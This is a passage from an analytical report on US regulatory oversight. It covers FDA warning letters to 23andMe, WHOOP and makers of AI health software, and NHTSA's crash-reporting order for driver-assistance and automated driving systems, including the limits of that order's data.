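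FDA ends a matter with a closeout letter, a practice it introduced for warning letters issued from September 2009. According to FDA's *About Warning and Close-Out Letters*, the company must have made the corrections, not just promised them, and FDA must have verified them, usually by inspecting again. FDA may refuse to close a matter on website corrections alone, because a company can easily restore a deleted claim.

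*Inside Warning Letters* (Li and Gibbs, 2025) compares this timetable with 3,678 letters that FDA had issued since January 2020. On average, 124 days passed between the end of an inspection or similar review and the letter. The manual allows 30 working days, or about six weeks, a figure that leaves out the lawyers' review. FDA took another 19 days on average to post a letter, but the delay varied widely. On 2 February 2021 it reviewed Marci Beauty's website and issued a letter the same day, then took 245 days to publish it.

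Li and Gibbs found closeout letters for only 431 of the 3,678 warning letters, or 11.7%, and those closeouts took 486 days on average. Some of the warning letters were too recent for FDA to have closed them, but Li and Gibbs expected that the great majority of companies with open letters would never receive a closeout.

### 23andMe

23andMe, a California company backed by Google, sold a saliva collection kit and analysed customers' samples for ancestry and health risks. FDA officials began discussing the service with the company in July 2009. Their concern extended to Pathway Genomics of San Diego the next spring, when it announced plans to sell its kits in Walgreens pharmacies. FDA wrote to Pathway in May 2010, according to California Healthline's *FDA To Oversee Genetic Test Kits Aimed at Consumers*. On 10 June, FDA wrote to 23andMe, Navigenics, deCode Genetics, Knome and Illumina to say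 that their tests were devices and to request applications for approval, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Asserts Authority Over Genetic Test Products Sold Directly to Consumers* (2010).

23andMe (2010) described the letter to customers more mildly, as FDA's view that its service "may be subject to FDA regulation". The company replied, sought a meeting and kept selling. It filed its first application for 510(k) clearance in July 2012, just over two years after the letter, and a second that September. FDA asked for more information on both. In January 2013 the company wrote that it was still completing some of the studies and planning others. When the information did not arrive, FDA treated the applications as withdrawn. The agency heard nothing from the company after May, and then learned of new advertising, including television commercials.

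FDA sent the warning letter, *23andMe, Inc. 11/22/13* (2013), on 22 November 2013, 1,261 days after the June 2010 letter. By then, according to FDA, there had been more than 14 meetings and calls and hundreds of emails. The company's website was offering reports on 254 diseases and conditions. FDA was most worried about reports on BRCA genes, which affect the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and on how people respond to drugs such as the blood thinner warfarin. It warned that a false positive could lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery, and that a wrong drug result could lead a patient to change a dose without a doctor. It did not report any actual injury. FDA told 23andMe that it "must immediately discontinue marketing" the service until it had authorisation.

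FDA posted the letter, dated 22 November, on Monday 25 November (Perrone, 2013, *FDA tells 23andMe to halt sales of genetic test*). The same day, 23andMe (2013) admitted that it had not met FDA's expectations on timing and communication. On 5 December, 13 days after the letter, 23andMe (2013) announced that it would stop giving health reports to new customers. Anyone who had bought a kit before 22 November would still get theirs, and later buyers could get a refund. The company kept selling ancestry reports and gave customers their uninterpreted raw genetic data. FDA closed the matter on 25 March 2014, 123 days after the letter, according to FDAnews' *23andMe Pulls Tests From Market as Part of Warning Letter Closeout*.

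In February 2015, 15 months after the warning letter, FDA authorised 23andMe's test for whether customers carried a gene for Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. In April 2017 it authorised the company's reports on customers' own genetic risk of ten conditions, including Parkinson's disease. 23andMe later advertised itself as the only company with several FDA clearances for genetic health reports.

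23andMe gave in quickly to the warning letter after more than four years of discussion had failed. It had reason to give in, because it had already applied for clearance, which made it hard to argue that its tests were not devices, and it could still sell ancestry reports to keep the business running. But the years of talks had let the company build up its customer base with unproven reports, a small example of the weak default that Cortez warned about.

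By 2013 FDA had little chance to show that it treated competitors alike. Stanford Law School's *The FDA Drops an Anvil on 23andMe* (2013) called 23andMe "the only remaining substantial pillar" of consumer genetic testing. New sellers appeared later, and *FDA Warns Three Companies Over DTC Genetic Tests* (Mezher, 2015) reported that in November 2015 FDA wrote to three of them, DNA4Life, DNA-CardioCheck and Interleukin Genetics, about selling tests without clearance. FDA held the same position for more than five years, at least on consumer genetic tests.

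### WHOOP refuses

WHOOP, based in Boston, makes a screenless fitness band that tracks sleep, heart rate and exercise. On 8 May 2025, without having asked FDA for clearance, it announced Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates the wearer's blood pressure once a day. The feature combines pulse readings taken by light sensors during sleep with heart rate and demographic information, and users first calibrate it with an ordinary cuff.

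FDA officials discussed the feature with the company on 15 May, a week after the announcement, and again on 27 May. By the end of the calls, WHOOP had told FDA that it intended to keep marketing the feature. WHOOP set out its case in a letter of 2 June, relying on the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law under which software is not a device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease.

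FDA's warning letter to WHOOP is dated 14 July 2025, 60 days after the first meeting. In *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025), the agency argued that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the feature was a device regardless of the company's disclaimers. It noted that it had cleared other blood-pressure monitors whose labels did not mention diagnosis. It also cited WHOOP's phrase "medical-grade health & performance insights", a gauge that marked readings in green, yellow and orange, and evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

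FDA had for years chosen not to regulate low-risk products sold for general wellness, under its guidance *General Wellness: Policy for Low Risk Devices*. As a fallback, it argued that the feature would not qualify even if WHOOP sold it purely for wellness, because a wrong blood-pressure reading is not low risk. A falsely low reading could reassure someone with hypertension, which often has no symptoms, and delay treatment that would prevent a stroke or heart attack.

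FDA published the letter a day later, compared with an average of 19 days. On 15 July WHOOP said that it "respectfully disagree[d]", and its chief executive, Will Ahmed, called FDA's action misguided. On 14 August, after the deadline to reply had passed, Bloomberg's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported that the company would not disable the feature. Ahmed also made the company's case on the business channel CNBC. WHOOP appealed to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, whose department includes FDA. In June Kennedy had named WHOOP among the wearable products that Americans could use to take control of their health.

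Several specialists thought FDA's main argument went too far. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, compared the feature with heart-rate and blood-oxygen monitors. Abnormal readings from those can also indicate disease, yet FDA had long allowed companies to sell versions for sport and wellness without clearance. Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, wrote that by FDA's reasoning a bathroom scale would be a medical device, because weight is tied to the diagnosis of obesity.

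FDA treated WHOOP like its rivals in blood-pressure monitoring, although the comparison with oxygen monitors is a fair challenge to the agency's consistency across types of product. According to Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2025), FDA had cleared the first wearable blood-pressure monitor only days before the letter. In September it cleared an Apple feature that notifies users of possible hypertension. Those companies had paid for studies and waited for FDA's decision, while WHOOP offered customers something similar without doing either. Karow, who advises device companies, also thought WHOOP had made its position worse by grouping the feature with its FDA-cleared medical functions in its most expensive subscription.

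WHOOP's refusal brought no visible penalty, although FDA could have sought an injunction or asked a court to seize the product. According to Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech*, the claims remained on WHOOP's website while FDA kept the warning letter posted on its site.

### The policy changes

On 6 January 2026, 176 days after its warning letter to WHOOP, FDA revised its general wellness guidance. A company may now give users readings such as blood pressure without FDA review if it offers them for wellness rather than medical purposes. The product must not steer users towards a particular treatment, and the company must not present it as "medical grade" or as a substitute for an FDA-cleared device. FDA added an example that appears to cover daily blood-pressure readings like WHOOP's, if the values are validated. Devices that pierce the skin, such as continuous glucose monitors,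 still need clearance.

FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, gave a simpler summary that day on Fox Business, saying that a device or software "simply providing information" could avoid FDA regulation. Blank Rome's lawyers warned companies not to rely on it, because the written conditions are narrower and commissioners change. They also thought WHOOP did not yet qualify, because it was still making the medical-grade claim.

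Karow found later in January that WHOOP had dropped the terms "medical" and "clinical grade" from its description of the feature but seemed to have changed little else. The new guidance does not cover the colour coding that FDA had objected to.

FDA closed the matter on 17 June 2026, 338 days after the warning letter. In *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), the agency cited the updated guidance and credited changes that the company had made to the feature and its labelling "in response to our Warning Letter", but did not list them. It limited the decision to the feature "as modified", leaving open what it would do about later versions.

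The closeout can be read as a success for the warning letter, because WHOOP changed the feature and gave up a claim that implied medical accuracy. It can also be read as a win for WHOOP, because the company kept selling blood-pressure readings throughout and the agency rewrote its policy to allow them.

The second account fits the dates and the arguments better. FDA had been pressing WHOOP since May 2025, but the company changed its wording only after the new guidance. More importantly, FDA's position in July 2025 was that estimating blood pressure was too risky for the wellness policy however the company described it, so new wording alone would not have satisfied the agency. FDA dropped that argument in January. Without the new guidance, WHOOP would probably have had to apply for clearance or remove the feature.

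The letter still had some effect, because the guidance alone did not protect a product that its maker called medical grade. WHOOP had to make some concession to benefit from the guidance.

FDA also avoided deciding who was right about the law. It told 23andMe in 2014 that the company appeared to have addressed the violations. It told WHOOP only that it "does not intend to enforce" the device requirements, and under the guidance it doesn't examine whether such a product is a device. A future commissioner could therefore withdraw the policy and revive the July 2025 argument.

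WHOOP refused and waited, as Wu had said a company could, and FDA backed down. It is hard to tell whether FDA was correcting a mistake or yielding to pressure. The specialists' criticisms were reasonable, but the health secretary was promoting wearables, and a falsely low reading was as dangerous in January as in July. To address that danger, FDA expects the values to be validated, but it leaves companies to do this without an FDA review before sale.

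### Letters to smaller makers of AI software

Exer Labs, in Denver, and SeniorLife Technologies, in Bellevue, Washington, received warning letters in the same year as WHOOP. Both sold software that analyses how a person moves and had registered it with FDA as measuring exercise equipment, a category of simple devices that are exempt from clearance if sold for purposes such as rehabilitation.

FDA objected because the companies were advertising much more than that. FDA's *Exer Labs, Inc. MARCS-CMS 699218* (2025), dated 10 February, quoted the company's invitation to "Use Clinical AI to Diagnose and Treat MSK [musculoskeletal] Disorders". The company also offered screening for patients with Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy. SeniorLife advertised a five-minute iPad eye-tracking test as a way to detect early signs of Alzheimer's. FDA's *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 707021* (2025),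 dated 21 August, also objected to the words "FDA Approved" and the agency's logo in app store listings for the company's app, which FDA had not approved.

In practice, the two companies had much less room to refuse than WHOOP, although the formal terms were the same. They had 15 business days to reply, faced the same threatened penalties, and received the same invitation to explain why they disagreed.

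One reason was that WHOOP had a legal argument that its feature was not a device. Exer Labs and SeniorLife had no similar argument, because they had registered their products as devices and were advertising the diagnosis of named diseases. The January 2026 guidance would not have helped them either, because it does not cover products sold for diagnosis.

The other reason was that FDA had inspected Exer Labs and SeniorLife. Device makers must keep written procedures for tasks such as handling complaints, training staff and correcting defects. FDA found seven failures of this kind at Exer Labs and four at SeniorLife, which also had no procedure for reporting injuries. Deleting every claim about diagnosis would not fix these problems. FDA made no such findings about WHOOP, and based its case against the company on its website, an article and what it had told officials.

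Exer Labs answered the inspectors in November 2024 with a plan to write the missing procedures by March 2025. FDA still sent the warning letter and judged parts of the plan inadequate. Under its manual, promised corrections generally don't prevent a letter. SeniorLife had not responded to the inspection findings almost five months after receiving them. It may have lacked the staff, since its president and co-founder had to deal with the inspector themselves, though defiance is also possible. WHOOP, by contrast, had an in-house legal team and a chief executive who could get on television.

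The wording of FDA's demands also varied. FDA asked Exer Labs and SeniorLife to "cease any activities" that broke the law, such as distributing their products for the disputed uses, and told 23andMe in 2013 that it must stop marketing at once. WHOOP, which had announced it would carry on, received the mildest wording of the four. FDA told it to act promptly on the violations but did not explicitly ask it to stop selling. FDA's manual leaves this wording to its staff, so the difference may be accidental.

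Because FDA objected to particular uses, Exer Labs and SeniorLife could each have returned to the exemption, without a new application, by limiting their claims to measuring exercise. They would have lost their main selling point, whereas WHOOP dropped an adjective and kept its feature. What the two companies did next is hard to trace, because FDA posts a recipient's reply only on request.

### How many letters concern AI

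FDA does not publish a separate count of warning letters about AI-enabled devices, so the available figures are rough. King & Spalding's *2025 Device Marketing Enforcement Letters* lists 31 letters from the FDA office that handles device marketing, including those to Exer Labs, SeniorLife and WHOOP. Its short product descriptions don't reliably identify AI. The entry for Exer Labs describes exercise equipment and omits the AI claims that led to the letter. FDA's letter to WHOOP does not mention AI, although the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA enforcement against SeniorLife, Whoop signal new line in the sand* treated the WHOOP and SeniorLife letters as cases about AI health apps.

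NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reported that an April letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab was the fourth from FDA to mention artificial intelligence. Purolea makes homeopathic drugs, and FDA raised the company's use of AI in trying to comply with the agency's rules, so the letter doesn't belong in a count of letters about AI devices. Even if the figure misses a few letters, FDA was clearly sending very few about AI. Most makers of AI health software have therefore had no direct warning and have had to learn from letters to others.

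Inferring FDA's policy from its warning letters is risky. Hogan Lovells concluded in 2025 that the agency was escalating enforcement against AI health software and narrowing the wellness exemption. A few months later, FDA widened its wellness policy. The firm's advice was sensible for products like SeniorLife's, which still need clearance, but wrong about where policy on wearables was heading.

### Speed, consistency and firm size

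Arnold & Porter compared WHOOP's case with the earlier case of Owlet, which sold a "smart sock" that tracks a baby's pulse and blood oxygen. FDA had told Owlet since 2016 that the sock was a medical device but did not send a warning letter until October 2021. FDA later authorised several versions of the sock.

| Company | First dated contact with FDA | Warning letter | Time between | Company's response |
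|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23andMe | July 2009 | 22 November 2013 | More than four years | Stopped health reports for new customers after 13 days |
| Owlet | 2016 | 5 October 2021 | About five years | Later obtained authorisation |
| Exer Labs | 17 October 2024 | 10 February 2025 | 116 days | Had promised new procedures before the letter |
| SeniorLife | 24 March 2025 | 21 August 2025 | 150 days | Had not answered the inspection findings |
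| WHOOP | 15 May 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 60 days | Refused publicly; changed its wording after the policy changed |

WHOOP's letter came fastest, perhaps because the company openly refused. 23andMe had kept the discussion going by filing applications and promising more studies, while still selling its reports. If that pattern is common, a company gains more time by negotiating slowly than by refusing. FDA may also have acted sooner on WHOOP in 2025 because it had just cleared a competing monitor and had years of experience with wearables.

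23andMe changed its service 13 days after receiving a warning letter, while WHOOP took roughly six months to change its wording. WHOOP's letter was closed out after 338 days, faster than the average of 486, but partly because FDA changed the standard. The number of days to closeout therefore can't distinguish a company that complied from one that held out until the agency changed its position.

These cases also don't show whether large firms get better treatment, because there are only five companies and they differ in too many other ways for anyone to isolate the effect of size. 23andMe was well funded and complied, so money alone doesn't explain WHOOP's refusal. WHOOP also had a better legal argument, a less alarming product than an Alzheimer's test and a supporter in the cabinet.

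Published letters also leave out companies that complied early, because FDA generally doesn't send a letter once a company has fixed the problem. These companies may be mostly small firms that couldn't afford to dispute FDA's position, or mostly large firms with good lawyers.

A batch of letters from December 2025 offers a better test. On one day, FDA wrote to 12 companies that sold breast binders, garments that flatten the chest, because they had not registered with the agency or listed the product. Since all 12 received the same complaint about the same kind of product at the same time, a researcher could check whether and how quickly each one registered or stopped selling, and whether the response varied with company size.

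## Crash reporting for automated driving, 2016 to 2026

Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA doesn't approve cars before they go on sale but looks for defects afterwards. For automated driving, it has done this mainly by demanding information, first from one start-up and later from more than a hundred companies at once.

### The letter to comma.ai

On 27 October 2016 NHTSA sent a special order to comma.ai, a start-up run by the programmer George Hotz. The company was preparing to sell the comma one, a $999 device that would let certain cars steer, accelerate and brake themselves on motorways. NHTSA asked how owners would install it, which cars it suited, in what conditions it was safe and how the company had tested it. Comma.ai had until 10 November to answer and faced fines of up to $21,000 a day if it did not. The agency also urged the company to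 delay sales until it could ensure the device was safe.

Hotz cancelled the comma one the next day. He complained on Twitter that NHTSA had opened with threats and made no attempt at dialogue, and said dealing with regulators and lawyers was not worth it.

NHTSA had not found a defect or banned anything. Its questions were reasonable for the maker of a device that takes over a car's steering, and a company about to sell one should have had most of the answers ready. But for a small company, two weeks of legal work and the risk of daily fines were enough to end the product.

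A month after the letter, comma.ai published its driving software as free, open-source code. It later sold hardware on which owners could install the software themselves.

### Voluntary self-assessments

For more advanced systems, which drive without constant human supervision, NHTSA began with requests. In September 2016 it asked developers to send it a letter covering 15 safety topics. A year later, in new guidance titled *Automated Driving Systems 2.0: A Vision for Safety*, it instead invited companies to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment". The assessment covered 12 topics, such as cybersecurity, crash protection and the conditions in which the system could operate. NHTSA did not approve the documents, and a company could test cars on public roads without writing one.

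Uber published its first self-assessment in November 2018, eight months after one of its test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate, recommended that NHTSA require the assessments and evaluate them, but NHTSA kept them voluntary.

Companies used the assessments to describe their methods and had no duty to mention later crashes, so the assessments would not have shown NHTSA what was happening on the road even if every company had taken part. They also left out driver-assistance systems, which were already in many customers' cars.

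NHTSA's existing rules did little to fill the gap. Under its early-warning rules, manufacturers report certain deaths and injuries every quarter, but only if someone has made a claim or alleged a defect. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, these reports don't identify cars with automated systems, small manufacturers don't have to report injuries, and companies that only operate automated vehicles don't report at all.

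In 2016, a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, became the first the NTSB investigated that involved a partly automated car. The NTSB then asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report both crashes and miles driven with such systems switched on. NHTSA eventually required the crash reports but not the mileage. In letters of April 2026, the NTSB (2026) closed its request and classed NHTSA's response as unacceptable.

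NHTSA never formally abandoned the self-assessments. Their paperwork clearance ran to February 2025, and the agency applied to extend it, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities*. But from 2021 the agency relied on a compulsory order to get information about crashes.

### The order of June 2021

NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01 to 108 named recipients on 29 June 2021. They included nearly all the large carmakers, the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise, and suppliers such as Nvidia, as well as Verizon, the power company Dominion Energy and a public bus authority in Livermore, California. Only companies that NHTSA names and serves have to report, so a newcomer has no duty to report until the agency notices and serves it. Because the order went to more than nine recipients, it needed paperwork clearance, and NHTSA first got a six-month emergency approval.

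The order divides driving technology into two groups, using a scale of automation from the engineering body SAE International. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human driver must pay full attention throughout. An automated driving system, at Levels 3 to 5, does all of the driving in at least some conditions. At Level 3, a driver must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, which includes Waymo's robotaxis, nobody needs to be ready as long as the car stays within the conditions its maker designed it for. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere. A prototype robotaxi counts as an automated driving system even with an employee in the driver's seat.

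A crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it began. Without the 30-second window, a crash would not be reportable if the system handed control back a second before impact. A car at 72 miles an hour travels 0.6 miles in 30 seconds, so the rule also covers some crashes in which the system played little part.

In the 2021 version, companies had one calendar day to report any crash that led to a death, hospital treatment, a deployed airbag or a towed vehicle, or that involved a "vulnerable road user" such as a pedestrian or cyclist. They had to update the report on the tenth day. Makers and operators of automated driving systems also had to report every other crash, however slight the damage, by the 15th of the next month. Makers of Level 2 systems did not. The database therefore included a robotaxi scraping a bollard but not a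 privately owned Tesla doing the same on Autopilot.

The deadline starts when a company has "notice" of a crash. NHTSA defined the term broadly, to include lawsuits, customer complaints and news stories, whether or not the company has checked the facts. But the definition covers only information that a company receives, so it doesn't oblige a carmaker to build a system for detecting crashes.

Companies may claim confidentiality for only three parts of a report: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating within the conditions its maker designed it for, and the narrative of the crash. NHTSA said it would publish the rest, because police reports and existing crash databases already make that kind of information public.

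### Three amendments

The first amendment, NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), took effect that August and only moved filing to a new website.

NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) took effect on 15 May 2023. It moved crashes whose only serious feature was a deployed airbag or a towed vehicle to a five-day reporting deadline. A system now counted as engaged even if the driver had tried to switch it on and it had not activated. NHTSA told companies to keep their confidentiality claims narrow, and it updated the list of recipients, adding the electric carmakers Rivian and Polestar. Inflation adjustments had raised the maximum fine to $26,315 per violation per day, and the maximum for a related series of violations to about $131.6 million.

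The third amendment, issued in April 2025 and effective from 16 June, made the largest changes. It ended the one-day deadline, the automatic ten-day update and the monthly filing from companies with nothing to report. Makers of Level 2 vehicles no longer had to report a crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. When several companies were involved with the same vehicle, one report was enough unless another company had different information.

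| Event | June 2021 | May 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or vulnerable road user | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days; a vulnerable road user counts only if struck |
| Airbag deployment only | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days |
| Towed vehicle only | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days for automated driving systems; no report for Level 2 |
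| Minor crash, automated driving system | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, unless another vehicle hit it and damage is likely to be $1,000 or less |
| Minor crash, Level 2 | No report | No report | No report |
| Month with nothing to declare | Report | Report | No report |

NHTSA argued for dropping the one-day deadline because it burdened companies considerably and helped the agency little. Companies had to keep staff on call on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly serious crash. Duplicate reports had sometimes confused investigators, who couldn't immediately tell that two reports described the same crash. These are good reasons for changing the rules on deadlines and duplicates. NHTSA gave a separate reason for treating a towed Level 2 car as less important than a towed robotaxi, arguing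 that a system with more control over the vehicle warrants more oversight.

### The 2026 renewal

On 6 March 2023, the White House budget office approved the order's questions for three years. NHTSA published its first notice about renewing that approval on 4 March 2026, two days before the third anniversary, which left no time for the months-long clearance process.

In that notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA asked for an "extension of a currently approved information collection". In a second notice with the same title, published on 26 May, NHTSA (2026) asked for the "reinstatement of a previously approved" one. Agencies normally use "reinstatement" when an approval has expired, so the approval seems to have lapsed between the two notices.

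The lapse could matter in an enforcement case, because nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid clearance number. A company that failed to report a crash during the gap would have had at least an argument against a fine. NHTSA might have replied that the Paperwork Reduction Act exempts investigations of specific companies, but it had been seeking clearance for the order since 2021. The lapse doesn't seem to have stopped the reports, since NHTSA was still publishing new ones every month in late May.

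The March notice drew fourteen comments, four of them from one person. Most supported renewal. In draft comments, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents state licensing agencies, called the order the only working mechanism that gives NHTSA timely, compulsory data on these crashes. The consumer group Consumer Reports (2026) also backed renewal but wanted stricter reporting. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), objected to continuing the order in its current form and asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from it.

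NHTSA left the order unchanged and asked the budget office to extend the order's clearance by three years. The request opened another 30 days for comment.

The carmakers also argued that NHTSA should have used notice-and-comment rulemaking. They said about a quarter of new vehicles had Level 2 features when it issued the order. By the 2025 model year, one common form of these features was available on roughly half of new vehicles, so an order written for an emerging technology would soon cover most new cars. This resembles Cortez's warning that temporary arrangements tend to become permanent, though NHTSA has revised this one three times in four years. The agency now plans to write the order into its regulations. A rule would give carmakers a full chance to contest its terms, and it would be much harder for a later administration to scrap than the order, which nearly disappeared.

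### What the reports show

NHTSA published its first summaries in June 2022, covering about ten months. Carmakers had reported 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems, including 273 from Tesla, 90 from Honda and 10 from Subaru. Companies had also reported 130 crashes involving automated driving systems, including 62 from Waymo, 34 from the shuttle operator Transdev and 23 from Cruise.

The number of reports has since grown a great deal. In 2026 NHTSA expected about 3,700 initial reports a year on Level 2 systems and 5,400 on automated driving systems. In May the agency said the Level 2 reports it was receiving under the 2025 rules were consistent with its estimate. The totals don't show which group is safer, because companies have to report minor crashes only for automated driving systems.

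The number of reports also varies widely between companies. NHTSA's estimate averages 86 Level 2 reports a year per carmaker, but Ford filed 35 in four and a half years, or about eight a year, according to the NTSB (2026) in its report on two fatal crashes of Ford cars. Tesla again filed most of the reports. Reuters counted 45 fatal crashes reported under the order by October 2024, 40 of them by Tesla.

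NHTSA uses the reports mainly to look for defects. In October 2024 it opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four reported crashes in which Full Self-Driving, the company's most advanced Level 2 system, was operating in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. Few people would have connected these crashes, which happened in different places, without a common database.

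The order has also revealed minor faults. In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after its cars hit objects such as gates and chains, drawing partly on reports filed under the order. A year later Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles. Minor collisions with gates seldom lead to police reports, so the monthly reports of minor crashes were useful. The 2025 amendment still requires such reports, exempting minor damage only when another vehicle hits the automated one.

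Researchers have found it harder to use the reports to measure safety. In a 2024 article in *Nature Communications*, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding used reports under the order and from California to compare about 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with about 35,000 of human-driven ones. They found the automated vehicles did better in most conditions but worse at dawn and dusk and when turning. They compared the circumstances of crashes, so they could not show how often each kind of vehicle crashed per mile.

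Waymo's researchers could calculate a crash rate because the company knows how far its cars have driven. In a 2025 study covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, they estimated that the rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 85% lower for Waymo's cars than for human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the study took its crash data from reports filed under the order, which gives outsiders a way to check the data.

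For Level 2 systems, researchers have turned to other data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 features with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. According to the NTSB, the cars with Level 2 features did not crash less often.

### Why raw counts mislead

Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. Firm A's cars send it a signal after an impact, so it learns of 95. Firm B relies on customer complaints and learns of 20. Both obey the order by reporting every crash they know of, but Firm A appears in the public database to have nearly five times as many crashes as Firm B.

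If Firm B installs the same technology as Firm A, its count will rise from 20 to 95 without any change in how its cars drive. A carmaker that expects newspapers to rank companies by crash count therefore has a reason not to improve its crash detection.

Mileage also matters. Suppose Firm A's customers drove 50 million miles with the system on and Firm B's drove 10 million.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
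| Actual reportable crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Crashes the firm detects and reports | 95 | 20 |
| Miles with the system on | 50 million | 10 million |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 2 | 10 |

Firm B's system crashes five times as often, but dividing reported crashes by miles alone makes the two firms look equally safe. To get the actual rate, an analyst also has to divide by the share of crashes that the firm detects. For Firm B, 20 crashes divided by 10 million miles and then by 0.2 gives 10 crashes per million miles.

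The second number is hard to obtain. An analyst could sample crashes from police records and check how many appear in the database, but the police often can't tell whether a Level 2 system was on. Comparing only very severe crashes helps because companies are more likely to hear about those. But a company can miss even a fatal crash, as the Ford cases below show.

Underreporting also distorts comparisons with human drivers. NHTSA estimates that about 60% of crashes by human drivers that cause only property damage are never reported to the police. Comparing a robotaxi company's complete log of minor collisions with police records would therefore make the robotaxis look worse than they are.

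Real companies differ in much the same way as the two imaginary ones. When NHTSA closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it found that Tesla's cars mostly alerted the company to crashes in which an airbag or similar device had fired. Only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment. Tesla's count was therefore incomplete, but it may have been more complete than those of rivals that received no such alerts. Tesla dominates the database because of some mixture of many cars, heavy use, better detection and possibly higher risk, and the counts don't show how much each contributes.

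Several groups have asked NHTSA to collect mileage. In May 2026 the agency again declined, saying that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare products, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. This fits how defect investigators work. They look for several crashes with a common cause, and four crashes in fog are worth investigating whatever the mileage. But NHTSA also publishes the data, and journalists and competitors will use it to compare companies whether or not the agency intended that. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the data do not account for miles travelled, but its recommended changes did not include reporting mileage.

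### Missing crashes

On 24 February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio and killed that car's driver. Eight days later another Mach-E hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia and killed two people. Both Fords were in BlueCruise's hands-free mode. Ford staff learned of the first crash nearly two weeks later from a post on an online forum, and of the second a month after it happened, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

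Both cars were in Ford programmes that send driving data to the company, and the car in Philadelphia started an emergency call about two seconds after the impact. But Ford had not designed the programmes to detect crashes, and they did not transmit basic signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment.

Of Ford's 35 crash reports up to December 2025, 16 were based on information from drivers or their representatives. Ford listed vehicle data as the source of only two, and the driver had in fact reported one of those crashes. The NTSB could not establish the source of another 11. It also found that manufacturers differed in how many crashes they reported and how they learned of them.

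Ford reported both fatal crashes once it knew of them, which is all the order requires. Consumer Reports called this reliance on notice a significant weakness and proposed requiring any company with the technical ability to monitor its cars to find and report their crashes. The NTSB went further in April 2026, recommending that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to carry equipment that notifies the manufacturer of reportable crashes.

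NHTSA kept its definition of notice the next month. It replied that the definition already covers information from any source, and that its staff check police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies have missed. These checks work best for spectacular crashes and are weaker for ordinary collisions in which nobody mentions that the car was steering itself. The NTSB's proposal would fix more of the problem, but it amounts to a new equipment standard, which NHTSA could not impose through a reporting order.

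### Redacted narratives

Companies can also withhold the narrative, the most useful part of a report because it explains how the other details fit together. The rest of the form is mostly short entries such as the date, the damage and the car's movement before the crash. Through 2025 Tesla routinely claimed confidentiality for its narratives while Waymo published its own, so outsiders could read that a Waymo was stationary when another car hit it but could seldom learn as much about a Tesla crash.

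Consumer Reports argued that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, count as confidential. The transport departments of Virginia and Texas made a similar complaint about access in 2026, and NHTSA replied that federal law bars it from giving confidential business information to anyone outside the agency, including states.

Companies have a reasonable interest in protecting some details, such as how their software classified an object before impact, and this justifies removing a sentence or two from a crash narrative. They must already mark the specific words they want to protect, and NHTSA can reject a claim. But to enforce this, the agency would have to review thousands of narratives a year, and in May it promised only to keep reviewing what companies had withheld.

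### Who bears the burden

NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours of staff time, or about $250 at its assumed wages. About 9,600 reports and updates a year from 110 companies add up to 19,208 hours, or about $2.4 million, down from 31,319 hours under the earlier rules.

The carmakers' alliance considered NHTSA's estimate of the industry's workload far too low, because companies have to examine every crash they hear about to decide whether it is reportable. Its members had been sending NHTSA about 18,000 claims and notices of crashes a year under the early-warning rules. If checking each one took even an hour, that work alone would nearly equal the estimate. Ford found that only 8 to 14% of the incidents it received were potentially reportable, and it had to investigate those further.

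NHTSA expects the order to burden small operators less, because a company with 20 shuttles has few crashes and watches its vehicles closely. Some commenters had earlier indicated that smaller companies also needed less time for each report. That is true of the reports themselves, but the one-day deadline and the monthly nil return took up small companies' time even when they had no crashes. The 2025 amendment removed both, so it probably helped small companies most relative to their size.

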